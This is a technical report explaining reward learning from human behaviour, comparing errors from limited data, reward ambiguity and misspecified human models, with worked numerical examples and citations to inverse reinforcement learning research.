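# Wrong Models of Human Behaviour and Reward Ambiguity: Which One Limits Reward Learning

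## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that works out what people want from what they do or choose. It produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, higher for what the person likes better. Engineers need such functions for reinforcement learning, in which a computer system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

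Economists faced the same problem earlier, for a different reason. They wanted to predict how people would respond to untried changes, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, so they needed to know the preferences behind people's purchases as well as the purchases themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and finds that they have converged on nearly the same mathematics.

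### The parts of a decision problem

A commuter travels to an office every morning. A *state* is a situation in which she may have to choose, and an *action* is one of her options there. At her home station, she can take a direct train or a route with a change. The direct train stops at a square in the town centre. The square is a new state with two actions, because two streets lead from it to the office.

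The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The direct train always reaches the square. The route with a change gets her to the office on time with probability 0.8. Otherwise, she misses the connection and arrives late.

The *reward* is a number for each step, written R(s, a, s′) because it can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Suppose this commuter cares only about travel time and loses one unit of reward for every ten minutes. She then loses 3 units on the direct train and 1 unit on the walk from the square by either street. On the route with a change, she loses 3 units when the connection holds and 7 when it fails.

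A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The *return* is the sum of all rewards after discounting. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "direct train on three days out of five" is part of a policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return she can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. With γ = 0.9 the two Q-values at the home station are:

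Q(home, direct) = −3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.9

Q(home, change) = 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−7) = −3.8

Changing trains is better, by the equivalent of one minute.

### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while *inverse* reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. For example, an observer who knows the timetable and has watched the commuter for some months tries to recover the numbers in her reward function. Ng and Russell (2000) first formally stated the problem in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they noted that a large set of rewards can fit the same policy.

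Most methods search in a loop. The program proposes a reward, computes the behaviour that a person with this reward would show, compares it with the record, and adjusts the proposal to shrink the difference. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best guess with a probability for every candidate reward, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

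The last factor represents what the observer believed beforehand. The observer also needs the middle factor, the probability of the behaviour given the reward, but cannot get it from the timetable or the record of journeys.

Route planning is the largest published application. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google inferred what drivers and two-wheeler riders care about from their past trips. The inputs included predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface condition. The team then measured how often the route with the highest inferred reward exactly matched the route the traveller took. This match rate rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

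### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip they preferred. About an hour of answers was enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

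To get from answers to rewards they used the Bradley–Terry rule, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write r(A) for the total reward over clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Christiano and colleagues chose the reward function that made the recorded answers as probable as possible under this rule, but they also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Without that assumption, the formula would give a mistake about two very different clips a probability close to zero, although people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

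*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives the rule as the standard basis for the reward models used in training language models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two of the rule's assumptions about people and says that both fail in practice. The first is that preferences depend only on differences in reward. The second is that preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the rule as a local approximation to a complicated process of giving feedback, useful because it is easy to fit.

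### The human model

Every method of reward learning assumes a rule, such as the Bradley–Terry rule, that turns a reward into behaviour. This rule is the *human model*, which other authors call a behavioural model or a planner. Without one, we can't infer what people want from a list of the trains they took or the clips they chose.

The human model is present even where nobody sets out to demonstrate or compare anything. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit one template, in which the person picks an option c from a set of options and picks better ones more often:

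P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ_d exp(β r(d))

The sum runs over all the options d in the set. For a comparison, the set has two members, and with β = 1 the template becomes the Bradley–Terry rule. For a demonstration, the set contains every course of action the person could have shown. When someone switches off a robot, the options are switching it off and letting it carry on, so the act is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. The set of options is an assumption, because nobody observes which alternatives a demonstrator had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences.

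Three models of multi-step human behaviour dominate, and Skalse and Abate (2024) call them the standard ones in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

**Optimality.** The person takes only actions with the highest Q-value:

P(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

Under this model the commuter changes trains every day. A single morning on the direct train would rule out the reward described above, even though taking it would lose her only a minute.

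**Boltzmann rationality.** Every action has some chance, and the chance grows exponentially with the Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she ignores the rewards and chooses at random. The commuter's two options differ by 0.1 units, so she changes trains on 52.5% of days at β = 1, 73% at β = 10 and more than 99% at β = 50. As β grows, the model approaches optimality, where she always picks the best action. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is much of the model's appeal. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weaker premise, that we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. The formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that.

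**Maximum causal entropy.** The person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a weight α sets the size of the bonus. She chooses the policy π that maximises

the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) )

The solution looks like Boltzmann rationality with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" Q-value that includes the bonuses still to come:

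P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α)

Q_soft(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α)

When α is close to zero the person behaves optimally, and when it is very large the rewards hardly affect her choices. "Causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness in her own choices. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used an earlier version that also counted randomness in the world. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risky actions wherever outcomes are uncertain.

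The last two models make the same predictions for a one-step choice, but they can differ when one choice leads to another. The commuter's direct train leads to a square with two equally good streets, and maximum causal entropy assigns value to having that choice. With α = 1, the choice adds log 2, about 0.69 units, which discounting reduces to 0.62. The soft Q-value of the direct train is therefore −3.28, against −3.8 for changing, so the model predicts that she takes the direct train on 63% of days. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and the same reward predicts 47.5%.

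Now suppose an observer infers her reward from a record that shows her taking the direct train on 63% of days, over so many years that chance plays no part. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy can conclude that she cares only about time. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality has to conclude that the direct train is worth about five minutes more to her than the other route, and will probably attribute this to a dislike of changing trains.

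It is hard to say which of the two is closer to how people choose. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy bonus as a rough picture of someone who avoids plans that a small slip would ruin. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses optimally but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as rain or a heavy bag, so the choices only appear random. The same equation can therefore represent a taste for variety or hidden reasons, while its close relative, Boltzmann rationality, usually represents error.

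Skalse and Abate's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes all three models as very simple and as essentially amounting to noisy optimality. None is a serious psychological theory, and the paper cites evidence that human data differ observably from data generated with such models. Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with a limited capacity to reason.

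### Copying a person and finding out what she wants

How much a poor human model matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. One use is to copy a demonstrator. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng proposed learning tasks such as driving by watching an expert. The reward is then only a means to good behaviour. Skalse and Abate observe that the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions in this case, as long as they help the imitation.

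The other use is to find out what the person wants, in order to advise her, act on her behalf or predict what she would do in new circumstances. For these purposes, the inferred reward itself has to be correct.

Both observers can reproduce the commuter's choices. The one who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that she dislikes changing trains, but if he feeds this reward back through the same human model, the mistake cancels out and he gets the direct train on 63% of days, as in the record. He makes a worse choice for her, however, if he books her ticket by picking the route with the higher value, because he will book the direct train and she would have been slightly better off changing. His prediction is also wrong if the city closes one of the two streets. He expects no difference, whereas under maximum causal entropy her use of the direct train falls to 47.5%.

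In Google Maps data from a set of metropolitan areas, the best reward fitted with a deterministic planner, which always follows the highest-reward route, matched 48.5% of car trips exactly. A Boltzmann-type model matched 49.9%, a maximum-entropy model 50.1%, and a hand-designed scoring rule 42.7%. The choice among the three standard human models therefore made little difference to copying routes, and these match rates are weak evidence that any of the three had found what drivers care about. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel decisions, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences, and that a reward which reproduces today's traffic may still mislead a transport planner about the effects of a toll or a road closure.

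From here on, this report covers the second use, finding out what people want, which is harder. An inferred reward can be wrong because there are too few observations, because several rewards predict the same behaviour, or because the human model does not fit the person. Which of these problems would still limit reward learning if the others were solved?

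## Three sources of error in an inferred reward

Suppose an observer could watch the commuter for ever, so that chance played no part in his record of her journeys. Any remaining errors would not come from a shortage of data. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, uses the same thought experiment to separate identification problems, which would remain with an unlimited sample, from statistical problems, which come from having a finite one. He considers identification the core problem of the social sciences, because larger samples make existing inferences more precise but do not allow new kinds of inference.

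Reward learning also has to keep its two identification problems apart: rival rewards and a wrong human model.

### Splitting the error

Skalse and Abate use g for the actual process that turns a person's reward into behaviour, and f for the human model that the observer assumes. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the behaviour g(R*). With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward R for which the human model predicts exactly this behaviour, so that f(R) = g(R*). All the rewards that satisfy this equation form the *data-consistent set*, L. The human model is *misspecified* if f and g differ.

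We also need a distance between rewards. It must never be negative, must be the same in both directions and must be zero between a reward and itself. It must also obey the triangle inequality, so going through a third reward is never shorter than going directly. Two different rewards may have a distance of zero, which is useful because adding 10 to the score of every video clip does not change which clip is better. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which is small exactly when optimising one reward instead of the other leads to little loss.

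The *diameter* of L is the largest distance between any two of its members, and the distance from a reward to L is the distance to the nearest member. Let R̂ be the observer's estimate from a limited record. Call the member of L nearest to the estimate R₁, and the member nearest to the true reward R₂. Going from R̂ to R* by way of R₁ and R₂ cannot be shorter than going directly:

distance(R̂, R*) ≤ distance(R̂, R₁) + distance(R₁, R₂) + distance(R₂, R*)

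Since R₁ and R₂ both belong to L, the distance between them is at most the diameter. Therefore

distance(R̂, R*) ≤ distance(R̂, L) + diameter(L) + distance(R*, L)

The first term is the *limited-data error*, which shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. The second is the *ambiguity* that remains because no amount of such data gives the observer grounds for preferring one member of L to another. The third is the error from *misspecification*, which is the gap between the true reward and the closest reward the observer could still believe in.

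If the human model is correct, R* fits the data and belongs to L, so the third term is zero. It can also be zero when the human model is wrong. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is really 2 infers reward differences twice as large as the true ones, but this error is zero under a distance that ignores overall scale. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the actual error can be smaller, for instance if the observer happens to pick the member of L nearest to R*.

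The terms are not independent, because the assumed human model determines L and L appears in all three. For the commuter, changing trains is better by the equivalent of one minute, but if she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the direct train on 47.5% of days. An observer who assumes optimality must then conclude that the two routes are worth exactly the same to her, because she takes both. If she changed trains every day, he could conclude only that changing was at least as good. Her mistakes therefore make his answer more precise but wrong. Kaido and Molinari, in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn economists that a wrong model can have this effect, making the set of fitting parameters spuriously small, and that researchers may take the small set as a sign of highly informative data.

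Some studies assume away one source of error to study another. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) assume that the data determine a single reward so they can study the effect of a wrong human model.

### One comparison worked through

A survey asks someone to choose between A and B many times, and she picks A 73.1% of the time. The *log-odds* of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, here log(0.731/0.269) = 1.0. Under the template that covers comparisons and demonstrations alike, the log-odds equal β times the reward difference:

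β × (r(A) − r(B)) = 1.0

For n choices with probability p, limited data gives the log-odds a standard error of about 1/√(n p (1 − p)). This is 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.023 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.55–1.45 to 0.96–1.04.

The ambiguity does not shrink, because the choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A difference of 1 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as a difference of 0.1 with β = 10. An observer who only has to choose between A and B for her can ignore this, since A has the higher reward either way. But it matters if A takes longer to get. If a unit of reward is worth ten minutes, as it is for the commuter, then A is worth a delay of ten minutes under the first reading and one minute under the second.

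Now suppose that the survey always lists A first, and that her tendency to pick the first option adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Her preference must then contribute −0.5, because −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0. She likes B better, and without the order effect she would pick A only 37.8% of the time. An observer whose human model omits order effects still infers +1.0.

With ten choices, he would have a standard error of about 0.71 and an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so he would have reason to doubt that A was better. With 100 choices, his estimate would be more than four standard errors above zero, and with 10,000 it would be 44 standard errors above. His estimate would still be wrong by about 1.5, and more data would only make him more confident that A was better when it was actually worse.

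Suppose that β is known to be 1 and that distance is the gap between two reward differences. The limited-data error in the inequality is then typically 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.023 after 10,000. In both cases, the ambiguity is 0 and the misspecification term is 1.5.

If the observer knows only that β is between 0.5 and 2, L contains every difference from 0.5 to 2. The ambiguity rises to 1.5, while the misspecification term falls to 1.0 because the nearest edge of L is now closer to −0.5. Allowing for uncertainty about β moves some of the error from misspecification to ambiguity, but the inferred sign is still wrong because no positive β can correct it.

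Order effects are a familiar problem in paired comparisons. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives the example of people who favour whatever is on the left. It describes a parameter that Davidson and Beaver added to the Bradley–Terry rule in 1977 to allow for such effects. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a parameter for language models that judge pairs of answers. An observer who knew that the effect was 1.5 could subtract it and recover −0.5, but one who did not know its size would also need choices with B listed first.

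He cannot tell from the survey that he needs the correction, because a reward difference of 1.0 reproduces the observed 73.1% perfectly. The mistake would show only if someone listed B first. Manski similarly argues that researchers can detect a model's failures where they have data, but that failures in its extrapolations beyond the data are inherently undetectable.

### When no reward fits

With three options, L can be empty. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73.1% of the time. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C are then both 1, so the log-odds of A over C should be 2. They are −1, so no reward can satisfy the rule. A maximum-likelihood program, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, will still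 return an answer.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what such an estimate converges to, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Write g(x) for the true probability of an observation x, and f(x | R) for the probability that the human model gives it under reward R. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model matches the truth:

D(R) = the expected value of log( g(x) / f(x | R) ), with x drawn from the true process

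The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. White showed that, under some technical conditions, the estimate converges to the reward with the smallest divergence.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. Maximum likelihood chooses the R with the highest average of log f(x | R) over the observations. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value, which we can split in two:

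E[log f(x | R)] = E[log g(x)] − D(R)

The first part on the right does not depend on R, so maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing D(R).

The three-term inequality still holds if L stands for the set of best-fitting rewards. There may be several, and Kaido and Molinari, who extend White's result to models that do not identify a single answer, call them the pseudo-true set. The third term then measures how far the true reward is from the best fit the human model allows.

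That compromise depends on how often the survey includes each comparison. In the cycle of A, B and C, every option gets the same score if the three comparisons appear equally often. If the survey compares A and B eight times as often as each of the other two pairs, the scores converge to about 0.8 for A, 0.4 for C and 0 for B. The observer then ranks C above B, although the respondent picks B over C 73.1% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example where the fitted scores put the second-best option first even without a cycle.

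The same thing can happen when the human model is right but the program cannot represent the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and people choose between them exactly as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, the fit raises this number because the first response usually wins. Even with unlimited data, the trained policy then favours the first response over the second, which is the best, and earns less reward on average than before training.

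*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) tested the convergence on two sets of artificial choices. One set followed the Bradley–Terry rule, and the other broke it in a way designed to leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the second. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the rule held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not.

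An observer with enough data can at least detect a misfit of this kind, because his predictions will disagree with the choices. White notes that a misspecified estimate may still be right about particular quantities. For example, someone who fits an exponential distribution to waiting times will get the mean wait right whatever the true distribution, because the estimated mean is the average of the data. But the same fit can be far off about the chance of a very long wait.

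Misspecification also invalidates the standard tests, and White offers corrected versions. The corrected tests reliably measure how far an estimate may be from the value it converges to as data grows, but not how far that value is from the truth.

### What reduces each error

| Error | More data of the same kind | A new kind of data | A better human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data | Helps | Helps if each observation is more informative | Little direct help, and extra unknowns call for more data |
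| Ambiguity | No help | Helps if the remaining rewards predict different behaviour in the new setting | Helps only if it rules out some of those rewards |
| Misspecification | No help, and false confidence can grow | Can expose the mistake, but does not correct it alone | Helps |

The first two rows are not sharply separated. Pukdee and colleagues show that the limited-data error depends on how well the comparisons connect the options to one another. If a survey compares A only with B, and C only with D, no number of responses will show whether A is better than C, so the error comes from ambiguity rather than a shortage of data. If the options are only weakly connected, the answer can still be found, but it takes a lot of data.

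They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of several collections and tested them all on one called UltraFeedback. Models trained on SHP, which was well connected to the test questions, reached 78.4% accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF, which has more comparisons about safety and was less well connected, reached 74.0%, although they separated good answers from bad ones by larger margins. The choice of questions affected accuracy even though the number of comparisons was the same.

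To reduce ambiguity, the new data have to come from a situation in which the remaining rewards predict different behaviour. In the survey, the observer could ask how many minutes the person would wait to get A instead of B. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate cite Cao and colleagues, who showed that watching someone in several environments can narrow down the reward.

An example from Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows how a better model of human behaviour can improve an inferred reward. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Two versions of a program use the same observations of her to estimate how much she values finishing, relative to how unpleasant the work is. One version models her as choosing optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task.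 When she does the work, its estimate rises only to about where it started, because it now attributes all her behaviour to noise. The other version allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A wrong assumption is not always worse than a shortage of data. Cai and colleagues compare two ways to estimate people's scores for N answers from n human comparisons. The first estimates every score freely, and its expected excess loss, a measure of how much worse it predicts choices than the true scores would, is about (N − 1)/(2n). The second assumes that people's scores are a multiple of the scores that a group of language-model judges share. It estimates only that multiple, so its expected excess loss is about Δ + 1/(2n), where Δ is the loss from the assumption being wrong, which more comparisons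 do not reduce.

With 21 answers and Δ = 0.01, the wrong assumption gives better predictions than the free estimate up to about 950 comparisons. By 9,500 comparisons, its expected loss is nearly ten times as large. This false assumption is about which scores are possible, not about how people choose, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A fixed error that is too small to matter with few comparisons can account for almost all of the error as comparisons accumulate.

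## Ambiguity that remains when the human model is right

If the data are unlimited and the human model is exactly right, any remaining error in the inferred reward comes from ambiguity. Whether that error matters depends on how the observer will use the reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced a way to analyse the remaining ambiguity for different kinds of data and different uses of the learned reward. Skalse and Abate later combined it with their analysis of misspecification.

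### Classes of equivalent rewards

A human model f divides all possible rewards into classes. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), which means that a person would behave the same way with either. If the human model is right, the data-consistent set is the class that contains the true reward.

We can also write a use of the reward as a function g. It might return the best policy, or a forecast of what the person will do when the timetable changes. The use *tolerates* the ambiguity if every reward in a class gives the same answer:

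if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The observer can then pick any member of the class. If the condition fails, some members lead to different answers, and a better algorithm cannot fix this because the classes depend only on the human model and the environment.

### Changes that leave preferences alone

A hiker at a fork can leave by an exit, which gives a reward of 8.2 immediately, or walk a trail in two stages. The first stage leads to a hut and gives 0, and the second leads to a summit and gives 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the trail is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 0.8 more than the exit.

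Now suppose she gets 4.5 from the first stage and 5 from the second. The trail is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the trail 69% of the time in both cases, so nobody watching her can tell whether she enjoys the whole walk or only the summit.

The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*. This change gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the reward for each step:

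R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is 5 at the hut and 0 everywhere else, so the first stage gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second loses 5. On a longer path, each intermediate state adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and these amounts cancel after discounting. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, the total discounted reward changes only by −Φ(start), which is the same for every path from that start.

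*Next-state redistribution* changes how the reward depends on chance without changing the expected reward. The commuter's route with a change has an expected reward of −3.8 because she loses 3 units when the connection holds and 7 when it fails. It would also be −3.8 if she lost 4.8 units when the connection held and gained 0.2 when it failed, since 0.8 × (−4.8) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −3.8. A commuter who hates missing the connection and one who is glad to miss it would therefore make the same choices. Redistribution can also give any reward to a step that never happens.

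The last change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, written as lists of numbers, is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing any preference. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

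Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed standardising rewards before comparing them. The standard version of the distance takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, find the shortest, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the effect of scale. A reward that has become zero everywhere stays at zero.
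3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

When someone chooses repeatedly between options A, B and C and nothing else changes, shaping can only add the same number to all three rewards, so the first step amounts to subtracting their average. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1 after the first step, and 0.71, 0 and −0.71 after the second. The comparisons are as follows.

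| Rewards for A, B and C | STARC distance from 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.21 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C rank them in the same order as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the distance between the two reward functions is not zero because policies can also randomise. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C is as good as choosing B, since both have an expected reward of 1. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the coin toss is better, with an expected reward of 5 compared with 1 for B.

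This distance is useful because it limits *regret*, the value that someone loses, by the true reward, when another reward guides the choice of policy. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁. If R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and Abate also proved a bound in the other direction: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same product. Any other distance with these two properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

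### What the standard human models reveal

A Boltzmann-rational person's choices show only the differences between her Q-values in each state. The hiker takes the trail 69% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.8, and with β = 1 the trail must be worth 0.8 more than the exit. The observer could subtract any number Φ(s) from all her Q-values in a state s and still predict the same choices, so he cannot infer their level.

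To see what this does to the reward, rearrange the definition of the Q-value:

expected R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected max_b Q(s′, b)

Subtracting Φ(s) from the Q-values in every state s adds γ × expected Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the right-hand side, which is potential shaping. The left-hand side contains only an expected reward, so the observer also can't tell how that reward is spread over the next states. This second ambiguity is called redistribution. Apart from these two ambiguities, the observer can recover the reward.

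The same argument applies to maximum causal entropy. Subtracting a number from every soft Q-value in a state lowers that state's soft value by the same amount, so each class again consists of rewards that differ by shaping and redistribution.

Neither change affects the order of policies, so under both models the observer recovers the complete order in the environment where he recorded the behaviour. The STARC distance between any two rewards in a class is therefore zero. If he does not know β or α, the reward is also ambiguous up to positive scaling, which preserves the order too. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity of these models unproblematic as long as the model is right and the reward is used only in the environment where the observer learned it. An assistant that acts for the hiker at this fork, or for the commuter on this timetable, does not need to find out which reward in the class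 is the true one.

An optimal person's choices reveal less about her reward. If the hiker never makes mistakes, she takes the trail every time, and the exit could be worth 8.2, 0 or −100. Similarly, a person who always picks A from options A, B and C could have any reward that puts A first. Her rewards for the three options could be (2, 1.99, 0) or (2, 0, 1.99), which differ sharply on B and C. The distance between two rewards that both put A first can be arbitrarily close to 0.87.

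Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves by counting that optimal behaviour cannot generally reveal how a reward function ranks policies. With three options, there are only seven possible sets of best actions to observe, but infinitely many possible rankings of policies. The exceptions are trivial, such as a single state with two actions.

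Optimal behaviour determines which policies are best only if the person sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. If two streets are equally good and she always walks down the same one, the observer cannot tell whether she prefers it. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every state, including states that an optimal person would never enter. A real record of her journeys would not include those states.

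Occasional mistakes are therefore informative when the observer has the right model of them. The observer can infer that the exit is nearly as good as the trail because the hiker exits 31% of the time. He could never learn this from someone who always chose correctly.

None of these guarantees holds once the environment changes. Suppose the railway improves the commuter's connection so that it holds with probability 0.95. If she loses 3 units when it holds and 7 when it fails, the connecting route is now worth −3.2 and beats the direct train at −3.9. If she loses 4.8 when it holds and gains 0.2 when it fails, the connecting route is worth −4.55 and she should take the direct train, although her past behaviour fits both rewards equally well. Skalse and Abate proved for all three standard models that if the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state, however slightly,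 every class contains pairs of rewards whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Unless actions never affect what happens next, the same is true of any change in the discount factor, which would also separate the hiker's two rewards. These worst cases rely on very large amounts of shaping or redistribution. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution can no longer produce alternative rewards and the proof for changed probabilities fails, but the assumption is safe only if the true reward has that form.

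### People who do not discount exponentially

If a person has no discount factor, an observer cannot avoid the problem by using the reward only where he learned it, with the person's own discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this point in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

The standard models discount *exponentially*, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. *Hyperbolic* discounting instead multiplies it by d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), so with k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Hyperbolic discounting could explain why Alice put off her tedious task. Many behavioural studies find that it fits people better than exponential discounting, partly because people change their minds as a cost or a reward gets closer.

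In Skalse and Abate's example, a woman can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. She can then exercise, which has a reward of −16 followed by 30 one step later, or go home, which has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

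Such a person's behaviour depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys it. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals, so under it all three behave optimally.

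Skalse and Abate built a Boltzmann version of each type. Suppose the woman is Boltzmann-sophisticated with β = 1, and that the observer knows this and also knows k, so his human model is exactly right. A construction from their proof gives a second reward that fits her behaviour just as well:

| | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buying the membership | −1 | 11 |
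| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |

The shifted reward adds 12 to buying and subtracts 24 from whatever she does next. She gives the next step half weight, so the two changes cancel when she decides whether to buy. Once she has bought the membership, both her options have lost 24, so the difference between them stays the same. Under either reward, she buys the membership 26.9% of the time, and after buying it she exercises 26.9% of the time. The two rewards are also indistinguishable if she is naïve.

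Now an adviser wants to use the inferred reward to recommend a plan. Her own preferences conflict over time, so if he wants a ranking of plans that will not reverse halfway through, he has to discount exponentially. With γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth

−1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9 under the original reward

11 − 0.9 × 40 + 0.81 × 30 = −0.7 under the shifted reward

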